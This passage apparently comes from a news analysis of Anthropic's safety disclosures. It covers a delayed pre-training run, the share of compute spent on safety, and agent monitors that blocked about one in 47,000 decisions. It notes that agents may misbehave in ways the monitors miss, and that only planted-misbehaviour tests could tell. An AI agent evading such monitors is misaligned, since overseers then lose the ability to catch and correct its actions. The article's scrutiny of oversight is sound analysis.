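Anthropic also delayed pre-training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted this. Tech Trenches argues that outsiders cannot verify the delay, because they did not see the original schedule and will not see the run begin, and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. However, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in a filing of 26 October. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so for now a filing gives outsiders more reason to believe such a claim than a blog post does. For this reason, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something.

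### Compute spent on safety

Anthropic has also proposed that companies report how much compute they spend on safety. Infobae reports Anthropic's first figures, which show that 6% of the compute for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety, including alignment, interpretability and evaluation. The share was 12% for research done with the help of AI agents. Anthropic cautions that safety research may need less compute than training large models, so a small share doesn't prove that a company is neglecting safety.

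The same set of measures includes the share of the company's research that Claude leads, which was 26% from August, and how closely the company supervises its agents. Its monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. The agents may seldom misbehave, or the monitors may miss most of their misbehaviour, and only tests with planted misbehaviour could show which is true.

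A low safety share currently has no consequences. A regulator could set a minimum, but the share can mislead in either direction. If a company doubled its total compute and raised safety compute by half, the share would fall from 6% to 4.5% even though safety research had grown. A company below the minimum could report a favourable week, or reclassify work that serves both purposes, such as interpretability used to improve training. METR's planned check might have tested how Anthropic divided safety from other work, but Anthropic dropped it. An outside auditor could prevent most of this manipulation by drawing projects at random from the whole year and classifying them without the company's help.
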